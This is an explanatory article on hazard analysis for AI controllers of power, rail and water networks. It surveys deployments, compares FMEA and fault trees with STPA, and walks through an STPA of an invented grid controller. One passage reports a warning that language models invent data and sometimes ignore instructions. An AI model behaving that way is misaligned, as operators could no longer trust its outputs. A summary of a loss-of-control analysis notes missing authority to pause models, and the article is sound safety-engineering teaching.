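# Hazard analysis of AI systems that control power, transport and water networks

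## What AI controllers do in power, transport and water, and what a hazard analysis asks

Before a system goes into service, engineers use hazard analysis to look for ways it could cause harm. They do this for aircraft, chemical plants and railway signalling. The result is usually a document that lists the unacceptable outcomes, the conditions that would cause them, and a safeguard against each. Hazard analysis now also has to cover AI controllers, which are AI systems whose outputs change the state of physical infrastructure, either directly or after a person approves them. The work is hard in power, transport and water networks partly because problems spread from one part of a network to another. A late train delays the train behind it, and a power line that trips shifts its load onto neighbouring lines.

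Some hazard analysis methods model the system as controllers, commands and feedback. Others map its tasks, people and information as networks to find what happens when a link fails. Both differ from the older practice of examining how each component might break, which is still widely used for hardware.

### A control loop, with and without a written rule

A town's water tank can be run by a simple control loop. A pump fills the tank, a level sensor measures the depth, and a controller switches the pump on when the reading falls below two metres and off when it passes four. Commands go out to the pump and readings come back. The controller acts only on the reading, so if the sensor sticks at three metres, the controller leaves the pump in whatever state it was in, and the tank overflows or runs dry even though the controller is following its rule correctly. Engineers call the stuck "three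 metres" part of the controller's process model, which is its representation of the current state of the thing it controls.

The tank controller's rule is one line long, so anyone can read it. A learned policy is a rule for choosing actions that comes from training on data or simulation rather than from a human author. Such policies are attractive in grid switching because a grid has so many possible configurations. *Power Grid Congestion Management via Topology Optimization with AlphaZero* (2022) used a test grid of 118 substations and 186 lines. Counting two possible positions for each end of each line and for each generator, load and storage unit gives an upper bound of 2^532 configurations. No engineer will write a rule for each of those, so a trained network steers the search towards promising ones. The drawback is that engineers cannot read the code to find out why the policy chose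 one switching action over another. The policy's process model is also harder to inspect, because it is a pattern spread across many inputs, where the tank controller's is a single reading. Engineers can test the policy, but only in the situations they think of testing.

A language-model agent uses a model trained on text to plan a job and call other software to carry it out. It also loosens the list of possible commands, which for the tank controller has only two entries. China Daily's *AI helps boost energy sector's smart shift* (2026) describes a plant manager who told an energy management system, in ordinary words, to put production first the next afternoon and charge the batteries while power was cheap. The system, which served a factory rather than a public grid, returned a complete schedule within seconds. For transmission grids, *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI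 and MCP Servers* (2026) proposes agents that break an engineer's request into study steps and run the simulation tools. It makes human oversight a design requirement, partly because the EU's AI Act mandates it.

Agents also make mistakes that a level switch cannot. In *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, Salah Khuhro, an executive at the grid-software vendor OATI, reports a 2026 panel discussion where a speaker from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory warned that language models invent classes of data and sometimes ignore instructions. An invented transformer in a report wastes time, but one in a switching command could do much more harm.

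### What is running today

AI so far controls rather little in grid control rooms and rail dispatching, but quite a lot in at least one waterworks. It may only advise, act once a person approves, or act alone. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) uses a finer scale. It distinguishes systems that need a person's approval from those that a supervisor can only interrupt, and adds a mode in which people set goals and limits. To illustrate where full automation would fit, it gives the example of load balancing within milliseconds, where people are too slow to help, but this example does not document an actual installation.

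In grid control rooms, AI advises human operators. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) calls GridOptions the first AI decision-support tool in the control room of a transmission operator. That operator is TenneT, which runs the Dutch high-voltage grid and employs one of the paper's authors, so the claim to be first is not fully independent. GridOptions presents evidence for and against several switching options instead of making a single recommendation. *Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control* (2025) reports that the tool covers only eight substations and that its slow calculations limit it to day-ahead planning, though even simple switching strategies could cut line congestion by 10 to 20%.

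Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan, in *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management*, describe a pilot at California's grid operator in which a language model checks requests to take equipment out of service for maintenance, flags unusual ones and suggests next steps. Operators keep the final decision. Khuhro, whose company built the tool, writes that it is now in production and processes more than 500 next-day requests in under eight minutes each night. The vendor's account describes reports and alerts for human reviewers, not direct control of equipment. The tool from EPRI (2026), the US Electric Power Research Institute, answers operators' plain-English questions about alarms and does not control equipment either.

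AI does act alone in the power sector, but at the edges of the grid. RAND's *AI and the Future of the U.S. Electric Grid* describes software that adjusts the heating and cooling of commercial buildings without a person approving each change. In Chengdu, according to People's Daily's *China leverages AI to accelerate power sector's intelligent transformation* (2026), electric car owners can sell power back to the grid. Once their cars join a virtual power plant, a platform that pools many small loads and batteries, AI will schedule charging and discharging within limits the owners set. China's virtual power plants had 20.428 gigawatts of adjustable capacity at the end of June 2026. This figure measures how much load the platforms could shift, not how much of it AI controls.

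The same state-media report describes a system that is harder to classify. Since July 2026, an AI platform has handled forecasting, dispatch and other jobs at a 10-gigawatt hydropower, wind and solar base on the Yalong River. The report does not state whether staff approve the dispatch schedules, which is the first thing a hazard analyst needs to find out. The closest example of grid switching that requires a person's approval is the demonstration that accompanied the 2022 AlphaZero work. When the simulated grid leaves its safe state, the software searches for switching actions that would restore it and checks that the resulting grid would survive the loss of another component. A human operator then makes the decision.

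Railways show how a system moves from one category towards another. DB InfraGO, which manages Germany's rail infrastructure, is rolling out a dispatching assistant called ADA-PMB (Zieger and Richta, 2025, *DB InfraGO's Automated Dispatching Assistant ADA-PMB*). The program takes a snapshot of trains, tracks and closures. An optimiser then has 60 seconds to find the train order, routes and speeds that minimise total delay. The program discards any answer that might be more than 10% worse than the best possible and turns the rest into recommendations, such as letting one train overtake another.

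Machine learning has only a supporting part here: it predicts speed profiles that serve as hints, so that the optimiser finishes sooner. Zieger and Richta rejected a purely learned dispatcher because nobody could explain its choices, and their company has a legal duty not to favour one train operator over another. (So "AI-based", as the trade press has it, is generous.)

At present a dispatcher reads ADA-PMB's recommendation in a separate window, finds the trains on the main control system and telephones the signal setter, who carries out the change. Because of these manual steps, recommendations go unused in the busiest moments, when they would help most. Trackopedia's *DB InfraGO deploys AI-based scheduling assistant ADA-PMB* gives the end of 2027 as the date for building the tool into dispatchers' workstations. The dispatcher will then click to accept a recommendation, and the instruction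 will go straight to the signal setter, who will also click to accept it. At that point ADA-PMB will act after approval. In transport, the examples of AI acting alone are mostly vehicles rather than systems that manage a whole network. Yu, Hulse and Irshad (2024), in *Understanding AI Risks in Transportation*, list driverless taxis, for instance, under full automation.

Of the three sectors, water has gone furthest in using AI for control. At the Hwaseong treatment plant in South Korea, the American Water Works Association (AWWA) found AI running the major treatment processes, from inlet valves and chemical dosing to filtration and energy use. Notes from the Tokyo Metropolitan Government describe human involvement in the AI-calculated chemical doses as "minimal", at a plant with a capacity of 260,000 cubic metres a day and 25 staff. According to K-water's *AI Water Treatment Plant* page,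 the pilot succeeded in April 2022 and K-water planned to extend the system to 43 plants by the end of 2024. The plan doesn't show that those plants now have the system. Hwaseong also shouldn't be taken as typical of the whole sector, or even of South Korea, where the City of Busan is still at the consulting stage and aims to complete its own AI infrastructure in 2029.

An AI system that only advises operators is not necessarily safer than one that acts on its own. Yu and colleagues write that a system in which people and automation share control has the hazards of human operation, the hazards of automation, and further hazards from the interaction between the two. They add that shared control need not be riskier overall, since people and automation can sometimes compensate for each other's failures. It does give the analyst more hazards to look for.

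### Loss, hazard and the rest of the vocabulary

A loss is an outcome the people responsible will not accept, such as deaths or a long blackout. A hazard is a state of the system that leads to a loss under worst-case conditions. Leveson and Thomas (2018), whose handbook sets out Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), explain the difference with a nuclear plant. A release of radioactive material is the hazard because the plant's engineers can control it. Deaths are the loss, and whether a release causes any depends on the wind and on where people live, which the engineers do not control.

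For a waterworks, the hazard might be that water leaves the plant with too little chlorine. A stuck dosing valve would not qualify, because it is only one of many causes of that hazard, and an analyst who lists it at this stage may never consider the others. The definition also leaves out probability. Yu and colleagues reserve that for "risk", which combines how likely a harmful event is with how bad it would be.

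The control structure is a diagram of which people and systems command which others, and what feedback they receive. In German rail dispatching, it would show the dispatcher above the signal setter and the signal setter above the trains, with instructions running down and train positions running up. An arrow means only that a channel exists. Leveson and Thomas insist that the diagram does not imply that instructions are obeyed or that feedback is accurate.

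In one of their examples, false feedback destroyed a spacecraft, the Mars Polar Lander. Its software was supposed to shut down the descent engines on touchdown, which it detected through sensors in the legs. When the legs unfolded, the sensors produced a false signal. The software's process model changed to "landed", and the software shut down the engines 40 metres above the ground.

An emergent risk arises from interaction between parts and can't be seen in any single part. RAND researchers found an example in thousands of simulations of a working grid. As they raised the number of grid operators who had AI, the performance of the whole grid began to decline, because operators with AI chose from a much wider range of actions and those without it struggled to understand and respond to them. Inspecting any one operator's AI would not have revealed this problem. The result comes from simulations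 in a working paper, so it shows that such an effect is possible but not how large it would be on a real grid.

Something similar could happen at the Hwaseong water treatment plant. According to Blue Dot Network's *Hwaseong Water Treatment Plant Background*, two firms built the autonomous operation, including chemical dosing, and six worked on energy management, including pump scheduling. Pumping when electricity is cheap could change how long water stands in the basins, and therefore the chemical dose it needs. This is a possibility for an analyst to check, not a reported fault.

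### Asking how each part can fail

In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), the analyst starts with the individual components and lists the ways each can fail, then traces what each failure would do to the system and estimates how often it will happen. For the water tank, the level sensor's failures include a stuck reading, no reading and a drifting reading, and the pump's include not starting and not stopping. A variant, failure modes, effects and criticality analysis, considers only the failures that can lead to a critical loss.

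A fault tree starts with one unwanted event and works down to its causes. For example, a tank overflows if the pump keeps running AND the high-level alarm fails, and the pump keeps running if the sensor sticks low OR the relay welds shut. Suppose, for illustration, that the sensor sticks with probability 0.01 a year, the relay welds with probability 0.02 a year, and the alarm fails on 5% of the occasions when it should sound. An OR roughly adds probabilities and an AND multiplies them, so the tank overflows with probability (0.01 + 0.02) × 0.05 = 0.0015 a year, or about once in 670 years. The multiplication is valid only if the failures are independent. If the alarm uses the same sensor as the controller, a stuck sensor defeats both, the probability rises to 0.01 + 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.011 a year, and the tank overflows about once in 90 years. A competent analyst would notice the shared sensor,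 but drawing a fault tree does not automatically reveal it.

Both methods start from something going wrong with a part, and that is where they can miss harm. Leveson and Thomas tell of the car ferries in Washington state. A local rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while its engine was off. On a ferry, a parked car moves with its engine off. The rental cars duly disabled themselves, nobody could drive them ashore, and the ferry system stood still until enough tow trucks arrived. The device worked, and so did the ferries. An FMEA of the device would list "fails to disable a stolen car" and perhaps "disables the car at random", and neither of those happened. A fault tree for "cars cannot leave the ferry" would have found the cause only if the analyst already knew about the device. (To be fair, any method needs somebody to think of rental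 cars and ferries together. What a list of failures lacks is a prompt to do so.)

Defenders of the older methods can fairly reply that pumps, relays and breakers do wear out, that their failure rates come from long experience, and that engineers can use those rates to calculate a figure that a regulator can compare with a limit. Yu and colleagues define safety in those terms, as a finding that risks stay within allowable probabilities, and describe reliability engineering as a long-standing discipline with standardised tools. Leveson and Thomas themselves grant that the methods' assumptions are true, or close enough, for the electromechanical systems that engineers used to build.

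They object to extending these methods to software and people, whose errors do not occur at random with a steady rate. They also give a reason to be careful with the figures even for hardware. The maker of one aircraft's lithium-ion batteries had calculated that a cell would vent once in 10 million flight hours, but in 2013 two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks. One bad estimate does not discredit a method, but it does show that a precise figure can be wrong. For an AI-run waterworks, it seems sensible to keep FMEA and fault trees for the pumps and valves and use another method for the dosing policy. The policy could set a harmful dose in weather that was absent from its training without malfunctioning, and nobody has a failure rate for that.

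### Safety as a control problem

Leveson's alternative is an accident model called STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). It treats an accident as a failure to keep the system within its safety constraints, the conditions it must meet to prevent hazards. For example, aircraft must stay a minimum distance apart, and water must leave the plant with enough chlorine in it. The handbook illustrates the model with air traffic control. If every airline flew whenever and wherever suited it best, they might all arrive at Heathrow at five in the afternoon. No airline would have malfunctioned, but the system would lack a controller with authority over the whole, enough feedback to know where the aircraft are, and instructions that keep them apart.

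In STAMP, component failures are still one of several ways that control can break down. STAMP is a set of assumptions about how accidents happen, and STPA is the method for applying them. Its four steps start with identifying losses and end with identifying the scenarios that could lead to unsafe commands. For an AI controller, the analyst asks which commands would be dangerous, in what circumstances, and what assumptions about the network would lead the controller to issue them, rather than how often it will fail. An analyst can ask these questions about a learned policy without being able to interpret its internal workings, which is much of STPA's appeal.

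STAMP is so broad that it gives analysts little direction. Leveson and Thomas count redundancy, operating procedures, regulation, insurance and culture all as forms of control, and claim that the model omits no cause of accidents. The quality of the analysis therefore depends largely on the procedure and on whoever draws the control diagram. Leveson and Thomas acknowledge that the diagram shows who commands what but does not normally show physical proximity. It may have no arrow between two pumps in the same basement, even though they will flood together.

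## Describing the system to be analysed, including one that does not exist yet

An analyst can find hazards only in the parts of a system that somebody has described. At a working treatment plant, she can walk the site, read the manuals and sit through a shift. When the AI controller is still a proposal, she may have only a slide deck and a few paragraphs of text, but this is still a good time to begin. Fleming and Leveson (2015), in *Including Safety during Early Development Phases of Future Air Traffic Management Concepts*, cite a defence-sector estimate that 70 to 80% of the decisions affecting safety are made in the concept stage of a project. The estimate dates from 1984, so the exact figure deserves little weight, but starting early still makes sense because once engineers have settled the main design, they can do little for safety beyond adding backup equipment and wider margins, both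 of which are expensive.

### Where to draw the boundary

Suppose a water company wants an AI controller to set the chlorine dose at a treatment works. The narrowest system boundary contains only the trained model, which takes in sensor readings and outputs a dose. That boundary suits a team testing the model, but it leaves out whatever determines whether the readings are right and whether anyone would notice a bad dose.

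If the analyst draws the system boundary around the control room, the analysis covers the operators, their alarms and the manual override, but not the managers who decide how many operators work at night and how often a technician cleans the chlorine analyser. Drawing the boundary around the whole company adds those managers and the contract with the AI's supplier. Including the regulator as well lets the analyst examine who sets the chlorine limit and how quickly the regulator learns of a breach. However, the diagram is then large and coarse, and the organisation paying for the analysis has no authority over many of the people in it.

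Leveson and Thomas recommend including the parts that the system's designers have some control over, since the aim is to change the system. But different parties control different parts. For example, the supplier of the dosing model can retrain it but cannot hire night staff. At Hwaseong, an analysis confined to either the dosing contract or the energy contract would have missed any effect of one on the other.

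Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) faced a similar choice outside infrastructure in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, where they analysed a generic AI company that uses its own coding agents. They drew the boundary at the edge of the company, so their six losses are losses to the company, such as loss of its intellectual property or of control over its own code. They concede that this appears to understate the stakes, because deaths or lost control of critical infrastructure would be losses to society. They kept the narrow boundary because they judged that mixing the two levels would have made the analysis too diffuse to produce requirements anyone could act on.

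Illness among a water company's customers belongs on the list of losses wherever the company draws the system boundary. STPA allows this because only the hazard has to lie inside the boundary.

### Whom to ask

Leveson and Thomas start by listing the stakeholders, such as users, operators and customers, and finding out what each values. The analyst then turns each value into a loss, so "electricity supply" becomes "loss of electricity supply". In practice, analysts tend to consult insiders. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) looked at what outsiders could add.

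The researchers studied Avola, a program that applies written rules on welfare benefits to advise caseworkers in a Dutch city on who is eligible. Avola is not infrastructure and has no learned policy. The researchers drafted a map of Avola and the bodies that oversee it, mostly from the city's public register of algorithms. They took large printed copies to two workshops, one for municipal staff and one for staff of the municipal ombudsman and civil society organisations. Participants worked alone for 40 minutes with the map and 11 questions, including "What is missing from the map?", then compared notes for another 40 minutes. Six of the study's eight participants annotated maps. The researchers merged these six maps into one and used it for an STPA.

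Each group added different things to the map. Municipal staff added the politicians above the tool, from the aldermen who commissioned it up to the national parliament. Civil society staff added complaint routes missing from the register, including the data protection authority and the civil courts. They also wanted to know whether the risk assessments still applied to the version of the software in use. Ombudsman staff added the least, mainly organisations that a citizen might turn to for help. One of them said that the exchange between citizen and caseworker was "the only human connection" on the map.

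de Troya and colleagues report that these contributions exposed hazards that the register alone would not have revealed, such as a citizen being unable to contest a wrong decision. It is hard to tell how much of the credit belongs to the participants. The researchers had also read the municipality's internal assessment of Avola's effects on fundamental rights, which supplied several of the most telling details, and they had no comparison map drawn by experts from the same documents. Nor did any caseworkers or benefit claimants take part. Still, the differences between the groups are a good reason to invite more than one of them. For the chlorine controller, the list might include a night-shift operator, the contractor who calibrates the analyser and a dialysis clinic, since chlorine left in the water can harm its patients.

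### How much detail to include

The first diagram can be simple. Leveson and Thomas start with one controller, one command and one controlled process, then break these down into more detail. They draw two or three pilots as a single "flight crew" and represent the many cockpit levers with one command, "climb". For a drone, they leave out the chain of radios and satellites between the remote pilot and the aircraft until they look for the reasons a command might go wrong.

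Each simplification leaves out detail. A box labelled "operators" does not show the handover between shifts, and a single arrow from the AI controller to a remote pump does not show the radio link that may delay the command. Carlucci and colleagues kept their model coarse because splitting every safeguard into its parts would have made it too dense to use, and they therefore describe their results as exploratory. A workable compromise is to split a box whenever two people inside it could see different information or give different orders.

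Leveson and Thomas advise against labelling arrows in a diagram "commands" or "status" when the analyst could write "open/close valves" or "wheel speed". An analyst cannot work out when a command would be dangerous without knowing what it does.

### Envisioned-world workshops

If a system has not been built, researchers can write an envisioned world, which is a description of the future system detailed enough to analyse. McLean, King and colleagues produced one over three online workshops for an AI manager of the roads in one Australian state (*Forecasting emergent risks in advanced AI systems*, 2023).

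In the first workshop they discussed which functions on the roads an AI system could take over from people and organisations. In the other two they built a structured model of the future system. They set its goals first, then worked out which people, software, equipment and infrastructure it would need. They also considered legal and ethical requirements such as privacy, and whether road users would trust the system. Throughout, they noted the consequences they could foresee, including unwelcome ones, for the later risk assessment.

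Two features of the procedure seem worth copying. The researchers started from an existing control-structure model of today's Australian roads, which made it harder to forget the police or the maintenance crews. They also stated their assumptions that the year is around 2050 and that people still drive some of the cars. The second assumption matters because an analyst who imagined only driverless cars would have no reason to study how human drivers respond to the AI.

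A drawback of starting from today's roads is that the imagined system may inherit today's division of labour. The workshops also included only the research team. The team had long experience of road safety, but the Avola study suggests that a signal technician or a lorry driver would have described the system somewhat differently. Nobody can yet check the description against a real system.

### The abstraction hierarchy

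The structured model McLean and colleagues built is an abstraction hierarchy, which comes from Work Domain Analysis. This method describes a workplace by its purposes and the means of achieving them, and leaves out the order in which people do things. The hierarchy normally has five levels. The entries below illustrate them for the goal of safe drinking water.

| Level | What the analyst records | Example |
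|---|---|---|
| Functional purpose | Why the system exists | Supply water that is safe to drink |
| Values and priority measures | How to judge whether it achieves its purpose | Chlorine concentration at the tap; number of customers told to boil their water |
| Purpose-related functions | What has to happen | Disinfection; storage; quality monitoring |
| Object-related processes | What the equipment can do | Inject chlorine; hold water while the chlorine works; measure what remains |
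| Physical objects | What the system consists of | Dosing pump; storage basin; chlorine analyser; AI dosing software |

Lines connect each entry to the entries above and below it. Following the lines upwards shows why something is there. For example, the dosing pump injects chlorine, which disinfects the water, which makes it safe to drink. Following them downwards shows how the system achieves a purpose. If no line connects "quality monitoring" to an instrument below it, the plan includes a function that nothing can carry out.

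This layout suits unbuilt systems because the upper levels change little when the technology does. An AI-run waterworks still has to disinfect water, so the analyst can fill in the top three levels with some confidence and keep the bottom two provisional. The hierarchy can also reveal when two functions depend on the same object. Here, "storage" and "disinfection" both connect to the storage basin, which is how the hierarchy would show the possible conflict at Hwaseong between pumping times and chemical dosing.

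The hierarchy does not show who may change the dose, who must approve the change or how soon anyone would find out that it was wrong. McLean and colleagues therefore used theirs to develop further maps of tasks and communication. An analyst applying STPA also needs a control structure.

### Reading a concept document for gaps

Large projects often have a concept of operations, a document in ordinary prose that sets out a planned system's goals, participants and activities before any engineering requirements exist. Fleming's MIT thesis, *Safety-driven early concept analysis and development* (2015), introduced Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA), a way of turning such a document into a control model.

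Fleming and Leveson demonstrate the method on a US plan for air traffic control in which each aircraft would follow a computed path through space and time from gate to gate. The analyst goes through the plan passage by passage and identifies the subject of each. She decides whether that subject acts as a controller, an actuator, a controlled process or a sensor, notes what it does in that role and gives her reasons. For example, a passage on "conformance monitoring", which means checking that an aircraft keeps to its path, describes two sensors, one on board and one on the ground. The analyst builds control loops from these results, then joins the loops into a control structure.

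She checks the structure for three sorts of trouble:

- **Responsibilities.** Every hazard needs at least one controller with the job of preventing it, and that controller's other goals must not conflict with the job.
- **Complete loops.** Each controller needs a proper goal, a way to act on the process and feedback about what the process is doing.
- **Coordination.** Two controllers may send inconsistent commands to the same process, or hold different process models of it.

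In the air traffic plan, controllers had to keep aircraft apart and on their agreed paths. An instruction that returned one aircraft to its path could send it towards another aircraft. Fleming and Leveson therefore proposed that separation take precedence in every procedure, algorithm and display. They also found that an aircraft might receive approved paths from both air traffic control and its airline. One of their remedies was for the airline to stop negotiating paths once a flight was active, which removes the conflict without adding equipment.

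An earlier official hazard analysis of the same plan considered a controller entering a path change wrongly, and gave the cause as "Human error". Fleming and Leveson are not neutral judges, since they chose this example to compare with their own method. But a designer can do much more with "separation takes precedence" than with "human error".

In their 2026 study of a generic AI developer, Carlucci and colleagues applied the method to documents written for other purposes. AI developers publish no concept of operations, so the researchers compiled one from published safety frameworks, risk reports, model documentation and legislation. They then tabulated each control relationship, listing the controller, its command, the process it acts on and the feedback it receives. Where the sources did not state who governs what, they wrote "absent", except for practices so common in the industry that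 their omission was not informative.

The 21-row table revealed about 50 separate points on which the description was incomplete or inconsistent. Four commands, including the one to pause or restrict a model's use, had no named executor. Five rows had no feedback channel, and three of those had no executor either. The sources named an officer who could allow a model into internal use before its full audit, but nobody who could cut that use back. An infrastructure analyst could look for the same imbalance, since a plan may state who can extend an AI controller to more pumping stations but not who can remove it from them.

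In a second pass, the researchers compared the requirements they had derived with outside evidence, such as operational research and investigative reporting. They marked each requirement as supported, violated or unknown, and turned each "unknown" into a specific disclosure request to the company.

Carlucci and colleagues stress that a gap in public documents need not be a gap in the company, which may have assigned the job to someone without publishing the fact. Their compilation could also hide gaps, since a duty that one company describes can make up for its absence from another company's account. They acknowledge that different analysts would plausibly draw different structures from the same sources, and they dropped several controllers from earlier drafts as duplicates. The count of 50 therefore shows that the procedure can extract many specific questions from prose that reads smoothly,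 but it doesn't measure how bad the documents were. A utility's own analyst could settle many of these questions with a phone call, and the ones that nobody can answer deserve the most attention.

### What a poor description looks like

Planning documents contain many paragraphs like this invented one: "An AI scheduler will control pumps across the district. Staff will intervene where necessary. The scheme will make the water supply more resilient."

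In the first sentence, the scheduler can start a pump, but the paragraph describes no feedback showing whether the pump started. Leveson and Thomas fill such gaps by working backwards from responsibilities. In their example, an aircraft's brake controller has to pulse the brakes during a skid, so it needs wheel speeds to detect one. The scheduler must not let a tank run dry, so it needs the tank's level and some sign that the reading is recent. The opposite fault also occurs, when feedback reaches people who cannot act on it. For example, a customer call centre may be the first to hear about low pressure but have no way to tell the scheduler.

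The statement "staff will intervene" leaves open who is on shift, who may overrule the scheduler and what would prompt them to do so. The Avola register similarly mentioned freedom-of-information requests without making clear which department handled them, so an ombudsman researcher doubted that the channel would be effective.

The goal "more resilient" has no measure, so nobody could say afterwards whether the scheme had met it, whereas "twelve hours' supply after the main pipe fails" can be tested. The municipality had the same problem with Avola's accuracy. Its internal assessment included a question about error metrics, and the answer was that errors were "so marginal that no number can be attached" to them. De Troya and colleagues add that complaints may have gone to individual caseworkers without anyone tallying them, in which case a repeated error could have kept looking like unrelated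 ones.

These checks catch blanks and contradictions but are much worse at catching statements that are complete and untrue. "The operator reviews every recommendation" has an owner, a command and feedback, so it passes even if the operator has four seconds for each review. In the Avola workshops, a civil society participant pointed out that the register stressed the caseworker's final say but could not convey the conditions in which caseworkers decide, which might include time pressure and the need to justify any disagreement with the software. The analyst has to get this information from the people who do the work or, if the system does not exist yet, from people who do the nearest existing job.

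## Analysing a power-grid controller with STPA, step by step

Suppose a grid company wants an AI controller to stop the power lines into a town from overloading. The town gets most of its electricity over three lines from a power station to the north, and the rest from a gas plant on its outskirts. The controller has three commands. It can change generator output, turning the northern station down and the gas plant up so that the lines carry less power. It can switch a line in or out of service, which reroutes the power. As a last resort, it can disconnect customers. An operator has to approve each command. The town and its numbers are invented.

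Leveson and Thomas divide STPA into four steps:

1. Define the losses, the hazards and the safety constraints.
2. Draw the control structure.
3. Identify the unsafe control actions. These are commands that lead to a hazard in a particular context because they are given, missing, mistimed or wrong in duration.
4. Identify loss scenarios, which explain why an unsafe control action would occur, or why a safe command would not have its proper effect.

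The steps are the same for any controller. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) counts people, teams, computer programs and language-model agents as controllers. A learned policy calls for extra questions about its training, but an analyst can do much of the analysis before she needs them.

### Step 1: losses and hazards

The company first lists the outcomes it will not accept: death or injury, a long loss of supply, and damage to equipment. It might also include the extra cost of running the gas plant. If it leaves cost out, the analyst records that decision so nobody later assumes the analysis covered cost.

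She then lists the hazards that could lead to those losses.

| Hazard | State of the grid | Possible losses |
|---|---|---|
| Overload | Power flows exceed what the lines can carry | Injury, loss of supply, damage |
| Needless cut | Customers are without power that the network could deliver | Injury, loss of supply |
| Hospital cut | A hospital has no grid supply | Injury |
| Live line | A line is live while people are working on it | Injury |

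Analysts normally number the losses and hazards so that they can trace every later finding back to them, but short names are enough in a small example. Leveson and Thomas suggest having no more than about seven to ten hazards at this stage, and advise against using the word "unsafe" in any of them. "The grid is in an unsafe state" would be true before any accident, and it doesn't specify anything an engineer could measure.

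Stating the opposite of a hazard produces a safety constraint, such as "power flows must stay within what the lines can carry". A second kind of constraint applies once the hazard has occurred, such as "if a flow exceeds its limit, the company must detect the overload and clear it before the line trips". This constraint doesn't specify how to clear the overload, because naming a solution this early can lead analysts to overlook a better one.

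### Step 2: the control structure

The diagram for the town has five controllers. One is the protection relay, which automatically disconnects ("trips") a line before it overheats.

| Controller | Commands | What it controls | Feedback it receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Rules on reliability and on which customers the company may disconnect | Grid company and its operators | Incident reports, audits |
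| Electricity market | Hourly output schedule | Generators | Offers from generators, metered output |
| Operator | Approve or reject a proposal; take over by hand | AI controller | Proposed commands, line readings, alarms |
| AI controller | Change generator output; switch a line; disconnect customers | Generators, line switches, customer circuits | Line flows, switch positions, generator output |
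| Protection relay | Trip the line | Circuit breaker at the end of the line | Current, measured on the spot |

An analyst can already see two problems. First, the generators take instructions from both the market and the AI controller. If the market schedule raises the northern station's output at five o'clock while the AI controller is lowering it, the company needs to have decided in advance which one the station follows. Second, the relay acts on the line without waiting for the AI controller, and no arrow on the diagram carries the time left before the relay trips.

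A controller needs a model of the system it controls, as well as the goal, means of acting and feedback that Fleming and Leveson look for in each loop. In *STPA Introduction*, Thomas (2024) takes the requirement for a model from the cybernetics pioneer W. Ross Ashby. The AI controller's model has to include how quickly the generators can change their output, or the controller will propose changes they cannot complete in time.

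The regulator belongs in the diagram because its rules determine which circuits the controller may disconnect. If the company's list of protected customers is a year old, a clinic that opened last month will not be on it.

### Step 3: unsafe control actions

Next the analyst takes each command and considers it under the four standard types. The hazard that could follow is in brackets.

| Command | Missing | Given | Wrong time or order | Wrong duration |
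|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change generator output | Makes no change while a line is above its limit and the generators could relieve it (overload) | Raises northern output while a line from the north is above its limit (overload) | Starts the change too late to finish before the line trips (overload) | Stops the change while the line is still above its limit (overload) |
| Switch a line | Switches nothing while a line is above its limit and the generators cannot relieve it in time (overload) | Opens a line while the others have no room for its power (overload). Closes a line while a crew is working on it (live line) | Opens a line before closing the one that should replace it (overload) | Not applicable |
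| Disconnect customers | Disconnects nobody while a line is above its limit and no other command can relieve it in time (overload) | Disconnects customers while the generators could relieve the line in time (needless cut). Disconnects a circuit that feeds a hospital (hospital cut) | Disconnects customers too late to prevent the trip (overload) | Keeps customers off after the lines can supply them again (needless cut). Reconnects them while the line would still overload (overload) |

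The 12 cells hold 14 unsafe control actions. Each should identify the controller, the type, the command, the context and the hazard. In "the AI controller closes a line while a crew is working on it", the words after "while" are the context. Without them the entry would be useless, because closing lines is part of the controller's job. Leveson and Thomas point out that engineers would never have included a command that was unsafe in every context.

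Leveson and Thomas would keep the entry even if somebody at the company objects that a crew locks a line's switches before starting work, so the controller could not close it. STPA considers the worst case, in which the crew has locked the wrong switch. The controller also should not send that command just because something else will probably stop it.

Switching has no duration problem because opening or closing a switch takes only a moment. The analyst treats a line left open too long as a missing "close" command. Leveson and Thomas call the four types provably complete, and they count a command that is too large, too small or in the wrong direction as a form of "given". Every unsafe command therefore fits in a column, though an analyst may still fail to think of it.

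Each entry then becomes a constraint on the AI controller. For instance, the controller must not close a line while a crew is working on it, and it must start any generator change early enough to finish before the line trips. Step 4 will quantify "early enough".

### From 12 cells to 384 combinations, and back

A cell has room for many contexts, and an analyst who records only the ones that come to mind may miss some. The context table is a more systematic alternative, which *A Systematic and Semi-Automatic Safety-Based Test Case Generation Approach* (2016) credits to Thomas. The analyst chooses the variables in the controller's process model that affect whether a command is safe, and then examines every combination of their values. For the town, she might choose five yes-or-no questions:

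- Is a line above its limit?
- Could the generators relieve it before it trips?
- Is one of the other lines out of service?
- Is a crew working on one of the lines?
- Do the circuits next in turn for disconnection feed a hospital?

Five such questions give 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32 contexts. With 3 commands and 4 types, that makes 3 × 4 × 32 = 384 combinations to consider. Each further yes-or-no question doubles the total, so ten questions would give 12,288.

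Asking about "a line" instead of each line separately keeps the number of contexts to 384. A yes-or-no question about each line in the AlphaZero study's test grid would give about 10^56. The analyst can reduce these 384 contexts much further with a few rules.

| Rule | Combinations left |
|---|---|
| Start with 12 cells and 32 contexts | 384 |
| Drop contexts that cannot occur. A crew works only on a line that is out of service, so 8 contexts go and 24 remain | 288 |
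| Merge contexts that differ only in a meaningless answer. If no line is overloaded, it makes no difference whether the generators could relieve one, so 18 remain | 216 |
| Drop the duration type for switching | 198 |
| For each command, ignore the questions that do not affect it | 99 |

For the last rule, the analyst ignores the crew and the hospital for generator changes, the hospital for switching, and the crew for disconnection, judging that they make no difference to those actions. That leaves 6 contexts for generator changes, 9 for switching and 12 for disconnection. Multiplying each by the number of types that apply and adding the results gives 6 × 4 + 9 × 3 + 12 × 4 = 99.

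*From STPA to Safe Behavior Models* (2024) gives the general rule that duration matters only for continuous commands, and it limits "too early" and "too late" to contexts where timing is relevant. Nine more of the 99 are plainly safe, since a missing command does no harm when no line is overloaded. The rest would take perhaps an afternoon to analyse.

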